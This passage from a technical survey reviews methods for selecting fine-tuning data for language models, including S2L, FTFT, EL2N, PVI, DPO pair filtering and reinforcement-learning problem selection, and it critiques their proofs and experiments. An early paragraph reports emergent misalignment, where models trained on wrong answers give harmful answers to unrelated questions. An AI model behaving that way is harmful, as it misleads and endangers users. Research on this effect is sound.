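The evidence on larger models is weaker. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each from coding, finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% of the responses correct. Performance improved steeply as the correct share rose to about 50%, then levelled off. The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of bad data. Its results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant, but its abstract and conclusion describe a dramatic loss. The point for 100% correct data in its graphs is the original GPT-4o, not a model fine-tuned only on correct responses, so the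 comparison cannot separate the harm done by wrong responses from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Wrong training answers may do damage that domain accuracy doesn't measure. Ouyang and colleagues also looked for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad answers in one field gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Outside coding, they saw noticeable effects only when about three quarters or more of the training data was wrong. In finance and law, subtly wrong answers caused more emergent misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but they reduced performance in the field itself by less.

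Many fine-tuning datasets now contain responses written by another language model, whose mistakes tend to follow a pattern. When Merdjanovska and colleagues trained small models on labels from large ones, the small models scored within about three F1 points of the large models. On OntoNotes, the small models reached 65.5, compared with 82.0 after training on clean labels. Ignoring suspicious words improved each dataset's average by at most two points. As with other systematic errors, the model being trained may assign these mistakes high confidence from the first epoch, so finding them requires checking a random sample against an independent source.

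## Getting the scores more cheaply

Building a data map requires a full training run, so using one to select a third of the data and then training on that third for the same number of epochs takes a third more computation than training once on everything. Researchers have tried to shrink the first run by recording the training dynamics of a smaller model, stopping after a few epochs, or scoring each example from a single checkpoint. (Predicting the scores from hidden states, as Qin and colleagues do, mainly saves annotation.) These shortcuts can all fail, for different reasons.

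### S2L: clustering a small model's loss trajectories

A *proxy model* is a smaller or cheaper model whose training dynamics guide the choice of data for another model. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SMALLTOLARGE (S2L)*, use one for supervised fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on the dataset. Theirs was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters.
2. Every 500 training steps, compute the loss of every example. The list of these losses is the example's loss trajectory.
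3. Group the trajectories into 100 clusters with *k*-means, which puts each trajectory in the cluster whose average it is closest to. If the data come from several sources, cluster each source separately.
4. Go through the clusters from smallest to largest. Divide the remaining budget by the number of remaining clusters, and draw that many examples at random from the next cluster, or take the whole cluster if it is smaller.

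The main dataset was MathInstruct, which has 262,040 maths problems with worked solutions. Three epochs in batches of 128 come to about 6,100 steps, so each trajectory has 12 losses. Computing these losses takes 12 passes over the data, which is more computation than training the proxy. But the proxy, Pythia-70M, is almost 40 times smaller than Phi-2, one of the models then trained on the selected data. In theory, training the proxy and computing the losses should take less than a fifth of the computation of one Phi-2 epoch.

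The paper's formula sums the loss over all tokens of a response. Anyone reimplementing the method should probably divide by the number of tokens, because otherwise the clusters may mostly separate long responses from short ones.

The last step works like the budget rule of Zheng and colleagues, but with clusters instead of intervals of a difficulty score. It gives extra weight to rare types of example, including rare types of error. Suppose there are 100 clusters and a budget of 50,000, so that each cluster gets at least 500 places. If 2,000 faulty solutions formed four clusters of 500, S2L would keep them all, raising their share from 0.8% of the dataset to 4% of the subset. A few examples from each of the smallest clusters are worth reading before training.

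#### Results on maths problems

The table shows Phi-2's average accuracy on tests that resemble the training data (in-domain) and on tests from other sources (out-of-domain).

| Training data for Phi-2 | Three in-domain tests | Three out-of-domain tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.8% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Random 50,000 | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| S2L, 50,000 | 55.8% | 58.7% | 57.3% |
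| All 262,040 | 55.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

(The published table prints the six-test averages under its out-of-domain heading. The out-of-domain averages above come from the individual test scores.)

S2L beat random selection by about three points on both groups of tests. It scored slightly higher than the full dataset on the in-domain tests and 1.6 points lower on the out-of-domain tests. All these runs had the same number of training steps, so Phi-2 was trained on each selected example about 16 times, and the smaller dataset saved no training time.

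In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on half of the data for the usual number of epochs, which halved the training time. Phi-3-mini did as well as it had with all the data. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.1% in-domain but fell from 53.1% to 47.4% out-of-domain. Almost all of that loss came from one test, SimulEq, where accuracy dropped from 50.2% to 31.9%. The experiment didn't compare this half with a random one, so it can't show whether S2L works better than random selection.

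The method seems fairly insensitive to its settings. It still worked when Yang and colleagues trained the proxy on only 100,000 of the examples and recorded its losses on all of them. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M worked about equally well as proxies. With only four checkpoints per trajectory, closely spaced ones from any stage of training worked better than ones spread over the whole run. On summaries of radiology reports, a model trained on 30,000 examples chosen by S2L matched or beat one trained on all 61,500, while a model trained on 30,000 random examples did worse than the one trained on the full set.

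### Similar losses, different gradients

Yang and colleagues justify S2L with a theorem. Suppose two examples have similar loss trajectories on the proxy, and each example's trajectory on the proxy is similar to its trajectory on the target model. The theorem states that the two examples then have similar gradients throughout the target's training, so one could replace the other. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) repeats this conclusion and treats examples with similar trajectories as redundant.

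Two examples can have identical loss trajectories without having similar gradients. Take a model with two parameters, *x* and *y*, and two examples whose losses are *x*² and *y*². If training on both starts at *x* = *y* = 1, the parameters shrink at the same rate, so the losses are equal at every checkpoint. But the gradients, (2*x*, 0) and (0, 2*y*), are perpendicular, so training on the first example alone would never reduce the loss on the second. An algebra problem and a geometry problem could likewise share a trajectory if the model learned them equally fast using different parameters.

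The theorem's bound is too loose to exclude such cases. Let *ε*′ bound the gap between the two trajectories on the target model, *C* the curvature of the losses and *D* the distance the parameters move from their starting point, and let *d* be the distance between two points on the training path. The bound is

‖∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ⱼ‖ ≤ (2*ε*′ + 2*CD*²) / *d*.

When the trajectories coincide, *ε*′ is zero, but the bound still includes 2*CD*²/*d*. In the example, *C* is 2, and *D* and *d* are both √2 if training reaches zero loss, so the bound is 5.7. Each gradient has a length of 2 at the start, so they can differ by at most 4, even if they point in opposite directions.

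The proof also contains an error. It bounds how much the gradients differ along the direction in which the parameters moved, then treats this as a bound on the whole difference. Suppose the losses are *x*²/2 + 10*y* and *x*²/2 − 10*y*, and training starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The two gradients with respect to *y* cancel, so *y* stays at zero and the losses remain identical while *x* falls to zero. Here *C*, *D* and *d* are all 1, so the gradients should differ by at most 2, but they differ by 20.

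S2L may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Yang and colleagues found that most of their clusters consisted mainly of one mathematical topic, and that this was less true of clusters built from the internal representations of a fully fine-tuned Phi-2. Sampling at random within a cluster should also keep some examples of each kind it contains.

### A later test of S2L

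*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) included S2L in a comparison on code and medical instructions. The scores are averages over four tests in each field and three training runs.

| Model and share of data used | Random | S2L | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, 79% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
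| CodeLlama-7B, 40% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, 63% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, 47% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, 31% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 48.5% |

S2L did no better than random selection, and it took longer in total than training on all the data. Selection alone took 0.95 hours for code and 0.72 for medicine, while training on everything took 1.13 and 0.99 hours. A small model needs far less arithmetic than a large one, but it often leaves much of a GPU idle.

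Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune S2L carefully. Their datasets were also smaller than MathInstruct, which combines 13 sources. Sampling evenly across clusters may help most when a few large sources would otherwise dominate the sample. Even so, their results are more recent and suggest that S2L's three-point lead over random selection may not hold on other data.

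CluSTER needs neither a proxy model nor training trajectories. It makes one pass over the data with the target model before fine-tuning and approximates each example's gradient from the response's token probabilities and final hidden states. It then clusters the examples by these approximations, keeps the same number from each cluster, and gives larger clusters more weight during training. Selection took less than 12 minutes. With 79% of the code data, CluSTER scored 56.8%, compared with 56.2% for random selection. Without the weights it scored 55.5%, so the weighting probably accounts for its advantage. Adding such weights to S2L would take little effort and might correct some of the imbalance created by sampling equally from each cluster.

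### FTFT: finding the ambiguous third with a small model

S2L samples every kind of trajectory, easy and hard. *FTFT* (Du, Gatt and Nguyen, 2023) instead trains a larger model on only the third of the examples with the highest variability on a small model. FTFT therefore relies more on the small model. If an example is hard for the small model but easy for the large one, S2L only puts it in a different cluster, whereas FTFT may select it in place of an example that would be more useful for training the large model.

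The model was DeBERTaV3-Large, a pretrained classifier, trained on the MNLI sentence pairs. The out-of-distribution test was AdversarialNLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. The last column averages the results on its three parts.

| Model that chose the ambiguous third | That model's own accuracy on MNLI | Large model on MNLI | Large model on AdversarialNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
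| None (trained on all data) | – | 91.2% | 49.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-Large itself | 91.2% | 90.9% | 49.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 87.8% | 90.8% | 49.3% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| ELECTRA-Small | 82.1% | 90.8% | 42.6% |
| TinyBERT | 67.3% | 89.3% | 36.8% |

Selecting data with DeBERTaV3-Small worked as well as selecting it with the large model itself, and took about a seventh of the training computation. The two weakest models worked poorly, but accuracy on MNLI would not have shown this. Training on the third of the data selected with ELECTRA-Small gave 90.8% accuracy on MNLI, the same as with DeBERTaV3-Small, but accuracy on AdversarialNLI was almost seven points lower. A team that selects data to improve robustness therefore has to test on unfamiliar data.

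The failure happens because variability is high for the examples a model learns gradually during the run, and which examples those are depends on the model. A capable model learns the easy examples by the end of the first epoch and spends the remaining epochs on the hard ones. A weak model spends the whole run on the easy examples and never learns the hard ones, whose probabilities stay low and flat. Its "ambiguous" third is therefore mostly easy examples.

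This suggests a way to check a guide without training the large model, which is to count the examples that are in neither the half with the highest variability nor the half with the lowest confidence. For a good guide, the two halves overlap almost completely, so nearly 50% of the data is in neither. If the two halves were unrelated, 25% of the data would be in neither. Du and colleagues found 47% for DeBERTaV3-Base and less than 20% for TinyBERT.

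Most of FTFT's saving comes from stopping the large model's training early. With DeBERTaV3-Small as the guide and the usual number of training steps, FTFT took 114% of the computation of ordinary training. With early stopping it took 52%, and accuracy on AdversarialNLI was 49.2%, about the same as with all the data. But Du and colleagues decided when to stop using development data from the out-of-distribution tests, which many teams won't have. They tested only classification and left text generation to future work.

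### Small proxies for larger language models

*Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning* (2024) offers some evidence about proxies for language models that write text, though its method doesn't use loss trajectories. It scores data with a smaller model from the same family as the target, and warns that the selection becomes close to random if the small model can't learn the task. This matches what happened with TinyBERT.

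*SPICE* (2026) reports that training 70-billion-parameter models on subsets chosen by models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters matched or beat LoRA fine-tuning on all the data. Qwen2-7B did worse with data chosen by Llama-2-7B than with data it chose itself. *SPICE* attributes this to limited transfer between model families. But Llama-2-7B is the weaker model, and Du and colleagues found that a guide's ability mattered more than its match with the target. Choosing the data with an equally capable model from another family would be a better test of *SPICE*'s explanation.

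Judgements about whole subsets transfer between models more easily than judgements about single examples. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same selected subsets. In a single check, the two models' rankings of the subsets had a correlation of 0.82. That is enough to discard the worst subsets with the smaller model, but probably not to choose between the best two.

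The proxy's training settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 versions of pretraining data using models with 70 million to a billion parameters. Raising the learning rate slightly was enough to reverse which of two datasets looked better on a small model. With a very low learning rate, the small model's ranking of the datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger, carefully tuned model.

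That remedy is unlikely to work for data maps, because a model that barely learns has nearly flat trajectories, but the warning still applies. Training a small proxy twice, with two reasonable learning rates, takes little computation and shows how much of the selection depends on the learning rate.

The newest models named in these tests date from 2024, even in papers from 2026, so it is uncertain how well a small proxy can choose data for the strongest current models. The gap in ability between proxy and target would be larger than in the tests, and an example that is ambiguous to the proxy may be trivial for the target.

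### EL2N: a few epochs, many runs

Another way to save computation is to stop the scoring run early. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, score an image by the length of its error vector after a few epochs, averaged over several training runs:

EL2N = mean over runs of ‖*p* − *y*‖.

Here *p* is the list of predicted class probabilities, and *y* has a 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. With two classes, the length is √2 times one minus the given label's probability. EL2N is then the same as low confidence, except that it averages over runs at one epoch instead of over epochs in one run. With more classes, the length also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. If a CIFAR-10 image's given label has probability 0.4, the length is 0.85 when one other class gets the remaining 0.6, and 0.63 when the nine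 others share it equally.

The score approximates the size of an example's gradient, which limits how much removing the example from one training step could change the loss on any other example. An example with a small gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, but one with a large gradient may still contribute little, because other gradients may cancel it.

Paul and colleagues could discard the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, but only about the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was best if they left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images, and they had to leave out more after randomising 10% of the labels. As with forgetting events, accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a small share of the data and chose the highest-scoring examples.

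EL2N saves less compute than it seems to, because its scores are averages over ten runs of 20 epochs each. That adds up to 200 epochs, as long as one full training run in the same CIFAR-10 setup. Scores from a single run worked less well. Fine-tuning leaves even less to save, since the whole run may last only three epochs. EL2N is also a doubtful choice for language data. Marion and colleagues, whom Yang and colleagues cite, found that choosing pretraining text by EL2N worked less well than keeping examples of middling perplexity, a measure based on average token loss.

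#### The result that did not reproduce

More surprisingly, the original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reported that GraNd, the average length of an example's gradient, could identify useful images in networks with random weights. If this were true, selection would require no training.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that GraNd scores from untrained networks simply reflect the length of the input. In a linear classifier, the length of the gradient is the length of the error vector times the length of the input. Before training, the error is about the same for every image, so the gradient's length depends mostly on the input's length, which mainly reflects the size of the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the scores did correlate strongly with input length. But selecting images by either measure was no better than selecting them at random,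 both in an updated version of the original code and in a new implementation.

Kirsch traced the discrepancy to a bug in Flax, the software library Paul and colleagues had used. When a program requested the checkpoint from step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead. The scores "before training" therefore came from trained networks. Kirsch did reproduce the EL2N results at epoch 20, and found that GraNd also worked at that stage. Paul and colleagues have corrected their paper, although its closing discussion still includes the claim that pruning sometimes works at initialisation.

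Anyone who scores data from saved checkpoints can catch this kind of error by measuring each checkpoint's accuracy. An untrained network should have about 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes.

### Pointwise usable information

A single checkpoint says more about an example that the model has not trained on, because the model cannot have memorised its label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, base a score on this idea. They fine-tune one model normally and a second one with every input left blank, so that it learns only how common each label is. For a held-out example with input *x* and label *y*, the pointwise usable information is

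PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | blank input).

PVI measures, in bits, how much the input helps the model predict the given label. With three equally common labels, the second model gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first model gives the label 0.95, PVI is 1.5 bits. If it gives 0.05, PVI is −2.7 bits, so the model would have done better to ignore the input. Such an example may be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten lowest-scoring test sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and judge some of them mislabelled. One is "Cynthia chewed.", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical.

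The second term depends only on the label, so within each class PVI ranks examples exactly as the held-out probability does. Klie and colleagues called this probability classification uncertainty, and it found human errors better than data-map confidence did. Between classes, PVI corrects for how common each label is. A probability of 0.3 is low for a label that makes up 90% of the data (−1.6 bits) but high for one that makes up 5% (+2.6 bits). This correction could reduce error detectors' tendency to flag examples from small classes, though Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test that.

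PVI is stable only when the model is good at the task. On SNLI, scores correlated above 0.80 between models and above 0.85 between seeds. On CoLA, which was harder for the models, correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. PVI also depends on the checkpoint. During ten epochs on SNLI, the average PVI on held-out examples declined after about the third epoch, well before accuracy fell noticeably, because the models' confidence in correct answers dropped first. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is therefore a better choice than the last one.

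The amount of computation saved depends on which data needs scoring. Scoring a new batch takes only one pass through an existing model, plus a count of how common each label is, which replaces the second model. Scoring the whole training set requires cross-validation. With five parts, this takes five training runs, each on four fifths of the data, or four times the computation of the single run used to make a data map.

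Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. IFD, a difficulty score for instruction data, also compares two likelihoods for each example. In Kim and colleagues' medical comparison, subsets chosen with IFD scored 0.4 to 2.4 points below random ones. So for written responses, no shortcut has yet beaten random selection reliably enough to be used without comparing it to a random subset of the same size.

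## Selecting preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a language model further on preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. A reinforcement learning problem comes with an answer that a program can check, such as the number that solves an equation. The model writes its own solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Both kinds of data have a counterpart to the probability a model assigns to an example's given label, so researchers have tried to select them in similar ways.

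### The probability behind a preference pair

A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For a prompt *x* with better response *y*⁺ and worse response *y*⁻, DPO computes the margin

*m* = β [ln(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))],

where β is a small constant. The margin rises when training favours the better response over the worse one. The function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) turns it into a probability, and the loss is −ln σ(*m*). The "given label" here is the choice of the better response, and σ(*m*) is the model's probability for it. Before training, the two models are identical, so every pair starts with a margin of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

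### Dropping the hardest pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a pair's difficulty by its *learned step*, the training step after which the margin stays above 0.4 (a probability of 0.60). They measured it on 300 pairs outside the training data, so the order of the training batches could not make a pair look easy. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets, learned the pairs in a similar order.

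Finding the learned step means evaluating the pairs after every update, which takes too much computation for a whole dataset. The actual selection therefore uses the loss on held-out pairs. For each of the four models, a pair's average held-out loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with its average learned step. The procedure is:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
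2. Use each model to compute the loss of the pairs in the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses of each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train on them from easiest to hardest.

This method is closer to cross-validation than to a data map, since it uses no intermediate checkpoints. The six half-size runs take as much computation as three epochs on the full dataset, whereas the final training lasts only one epoch.

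Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 test. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K |
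|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before DPO | 8.4% | 6.2% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | 6.2% | 4.6% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 48.8% |

The win rates rose a lot, but the comparison lacks a model trained on a random half of the pairs. The win rates for DPO on all pairs come from an earlier paper, and the researchers chose to train on half the pairs after seeing results on the same AlpacaEval prompts. The gains are also smaller after the correction for length, so longer responses explain part of them. In a separate experiment, models trained on the easy pairs in random order did about as well as those that saw them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit seems to come from leaving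 out the hard pairs and not from the ordering.

The filter removes many maths pairs because they tend to be difficult, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to less than half of what it was with all pairs. Some of that drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought accuracy back up to 28.6%. As with filters that remove small classes, comparing the mix of topics before and after selection is worthwhile.

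The best share of pairs to keep depends on the model. For Qwen2.5 models on a smaller, cleaner dataset, it was about 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Difficulty scores from the 3-billion model also helped the 7-billion model, but slightly less than its own scores did.

### Are the hardest pairs wrong?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs are mostly labeled correctly but exceed the model's capacity. To test for wrong labels, they swapped the better and worse responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause.

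The test rules out only the extreme case in which more than half of the hard pairs are mislabelled. If 30% were mislabelled, swapping all of them would correct that 30% but corrupt the other 70%. A more selective test used a separate reward model, which scores responses, to find and swap only the pairs that looked mislabelled. This raised length-controlled win rates by less than one point. The second test is better evidence, though it relies on the reward model being right about difficult pairs.

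The hardest half of the pairs is probably a mixture of label errors and difficult tasks. When the researchers read pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty, they found that the labels were correct but the tasks needed skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. However, they judged two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked only for punctuation, but the response marked as better added a long essay about a coastal ferry route. Hard pairs also did more harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain label errors, than in the cleaner dataset.

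Loss separates the two poorly because preferences are rarely clear-cut. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be noisy, and work out what this does to DPO. Suppose 60% of people would prefer response A to response B, and a further 30% of labels are flipped by mistake. The best-fitting model then gives A a probability of

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

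A pair that correctly marks A as better has a loss of 0.62, and one that wrongly marks B as better has a loss of 0.78. In the earlier example with 95 correct image labels and five wrong ones, the loss was 0.05 for a correct label and 3 for a wrong one. Liang and colleagues calculate that, for preference pairs like these, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of the best-fitting ones for correct pairs to reliably have a lower loss than wrong ones. A partly trained model is unlikely to be that accurate. Their method reduces the gradient of pairs whose labels the model assigns a very low probability, and periodically drops the pairs with the highest loss.

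### A data map without training dynamics

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the axes of the data map to candidate responses. The method scores several responses to each prompt, then plots their mean score on the vertical axis and the variance of their scores on the horizontal axis. It uses no checkpoints, so the map describes the responses and not how a model learns from them.

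The main scoring method has GPT-4o write a reference answer and measures how similar each response is to it. For a question about who sings a certain song in a film, the four responses score 0.22, 1.00, 0.08 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.14. Choosing the best response is easy because only the second gives just the correct name. High variance therefore marks an easy comparison here, unlike on an ordinary data map, where high variability marks an ambiguous example.

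Lee and colleagues set aside the third of the prompts with the highest variance, then split the rest by mean score. They expected the third with high scores and low variance to be the most useful, where all the responses are good and the choice between them is subtle. They tested this with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the model. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after training on all of the roughly 19,600 UltraFeedback prompts or on a third of them.

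| Model and method | Random third | High variance | Low variance, low scores | Low variance, high scores | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 13.5% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 4.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.8% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

The high-scoring third beat the full dataset with SimPO but not with DPO. For Llama-3-8B with DPO, the full dataset was better on all five measures the paper reports. The full dataset also had the higher win rate on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, in three of the four settings. On a second dataset of 5,240 human-labelled pairs, all the AlpacaEval results were within about one point of each other.

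The jump to 25.2% is hard to interpret. Selecting a third by high scores alone gave 4.8%, and selecting by low variance alone gave 6.3%. Combining the two rules may be that much better, or SimPO may be unstable at this dataset size. The paper describes a repetition with three random seeds as a SimPO experiment, but the repetition's figures match the DPO results. In that repetition, the selected third scored 16.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.2% for a random third and 18.0% for all data. On the other four measures, the selected and random thirds scored about the same.

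GPT-4o or its smaller version also judged the test responses, so selecting responses that resemble GPT-4o's might give an unfair advantage. This cannot be the whole explanation, because selection with an independent reward model worked even better (27.6%). Selection with GPT-4's original scores reached 16.3%, less than training on the full dataset.

The same scores can help check labels, but the published formula is flawed because it measures agreement between labels and scores by cosine similarity without first subtracting the averages. Suppose two responses have scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and labels of 4.5 and 4.0. The labels rank them in the wrong order, yet the cosine similarity is 0.99. For the song question, even labels in the right order would give only about 0.74 because the scores are so unequal, so a low value may only indicate high variance. An ordinary correlation coefficient, which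 subtracts the averages, would avoid both problems.

Gao and colleagues keep pairs that are easy for the model, while Lee and colleagues keep pairs that look difficult to judge. These rules conflict less than they seem to, because the score gap between two responses is a poor guide to how difficult the pair is for the model, as Gao and colleagues found when they compared the gap with held-out loss. A model may easily learn a subtle difference if it recurs in many pairs, such as the preferred response being more direct. Neither group tests the other's rule, so it is unknown which works better with the same model and budget.

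### Why some problems give no signal

For problems with checkable answers, the *pass rate* is the counterpart to the given label's probability. It is the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. Group-based methods such as GRPO sample several solutions to each problem and compare them. A correct solution typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

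Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to that update, although the model has used computation to write eight solutions.

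With a true pass rate *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both correct and wrong solutions is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is 99% for a pass rate of one half, 57% for 10% or 90%, and only 8% for 1% or 99%. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most productive. The variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), also peaks at a pass rate of one half. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images and text, proves for a simpler reinforcement learning method that the expected improvement from a problem has a lower bound proportional to this variance. The bound guarantees expected improvement on high-variance problems but does not rule out improvement on others.

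### Selecting by changes in accuracy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, rank problems by how much their pass rate varies during training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 maths problems, recorded each problem's average accuracy in every epoch, and computed the variance of those values. This variance is the square of a data map's variability, with the pass rate in place of the given label's probability.

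The score differs from the reward variance within a group. A problem the model solves half the time in every epoch has the highest possible reward variance but a historical variance of zero. The argument about useful groups therefore does not justify the ranking, which favours problems the model learned to solve during the run.

Wang and colleagues then trained new models on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. The table shows each run's best accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

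| Training data | Rank by historical variance | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0% |
| All 1,209 problems | – | 75.2% |
| Algebra problem | 1 | 74.0% |
| Number theory problem | 11 | 64.0% |
| Geometry problem | 13 | 74.4% |
| Precalculus problem | 605 | 71.8% |
| Geometry problem with a wrong recorded answer | 1,207 | 54.0% |
| Probability problem that is too difficult | 1,208 | 45.0% |
| Precalculus problem | 1,209 | 72.2% |

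Training on one problem can replace training on the whole set in this experiment, but the problem's rank by historical variance mattered little. The problem with the lowest variance worked better than several near the top. The two problems that clearly failed were those for which the model almost never produced the recorded answer and so almost never earned a reward. A comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the ranking a little more support. Averaged over six maths tests, training on the 16 top-ranked problems gave 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems and 42.8% for the full set.

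Much of the gain seems not to depend on the content of the problems. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps. Some of the improvement comes from the model learning to present its answer in the expected format. The results suggest that the model could already solve many of the test problems, so they offer little evidence about how to choose data for teaching it something new. The gains were also much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B, whose average across six tests rose from 17.5% to 19.8% with the full set and to 19.0% with the top-ranked problem.

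#### Following the average reward

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, use the whole trajectory of rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 maths problems and compared each problem's reward *r*ₖ in epoch *k* with the average reward *a*ₖ over all problems:

score = 1 − Σ(*r*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² / Σ(1 − *a*ₖ)².

A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. Suppose the average rewards in four successive epochs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A problem that follows this curve exactly scores 1. A problem that the model always solves scores 0, because the two sums are equal, and one that it always gets wrong scores −1.5. A problem with rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.91.

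The score therefore selects typical problems, which the model solves more often as training goes on. A problem's score also depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding thousands of easy problems would raise the average curve and change which of the original problems score well.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 40.5% |
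| All 8,523 problems | 32.5% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 57.0% |
| Random 1,389 | 25.8% | 66.0% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,138 with steady improvement | 28.3% | 74.6% | 61.9% | 54.9% |
| 1,389 with a score above 0.6 | 32.5% | 78.0% | 63.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the selected problems worked about as well as training on the full set. The selected problems' 1.4-point lead over the full set on MATH500 is only seven questions, but their 12-point lead over random problems is 60, too many to attribute to chance in the test. However, the random result is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on just 16 random problems, and it reached 76.0% on MATH500. They used different problems, a different training method and a different choice of checkpoint, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a random set of 1,389 problems might have done much better in Li and colleagues' setup with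 other training settings.

Like a data map, both scores require a training run on the full set first, so they save computation only if someone reuses the selected problems.

### Problems labelled "unlearnable"

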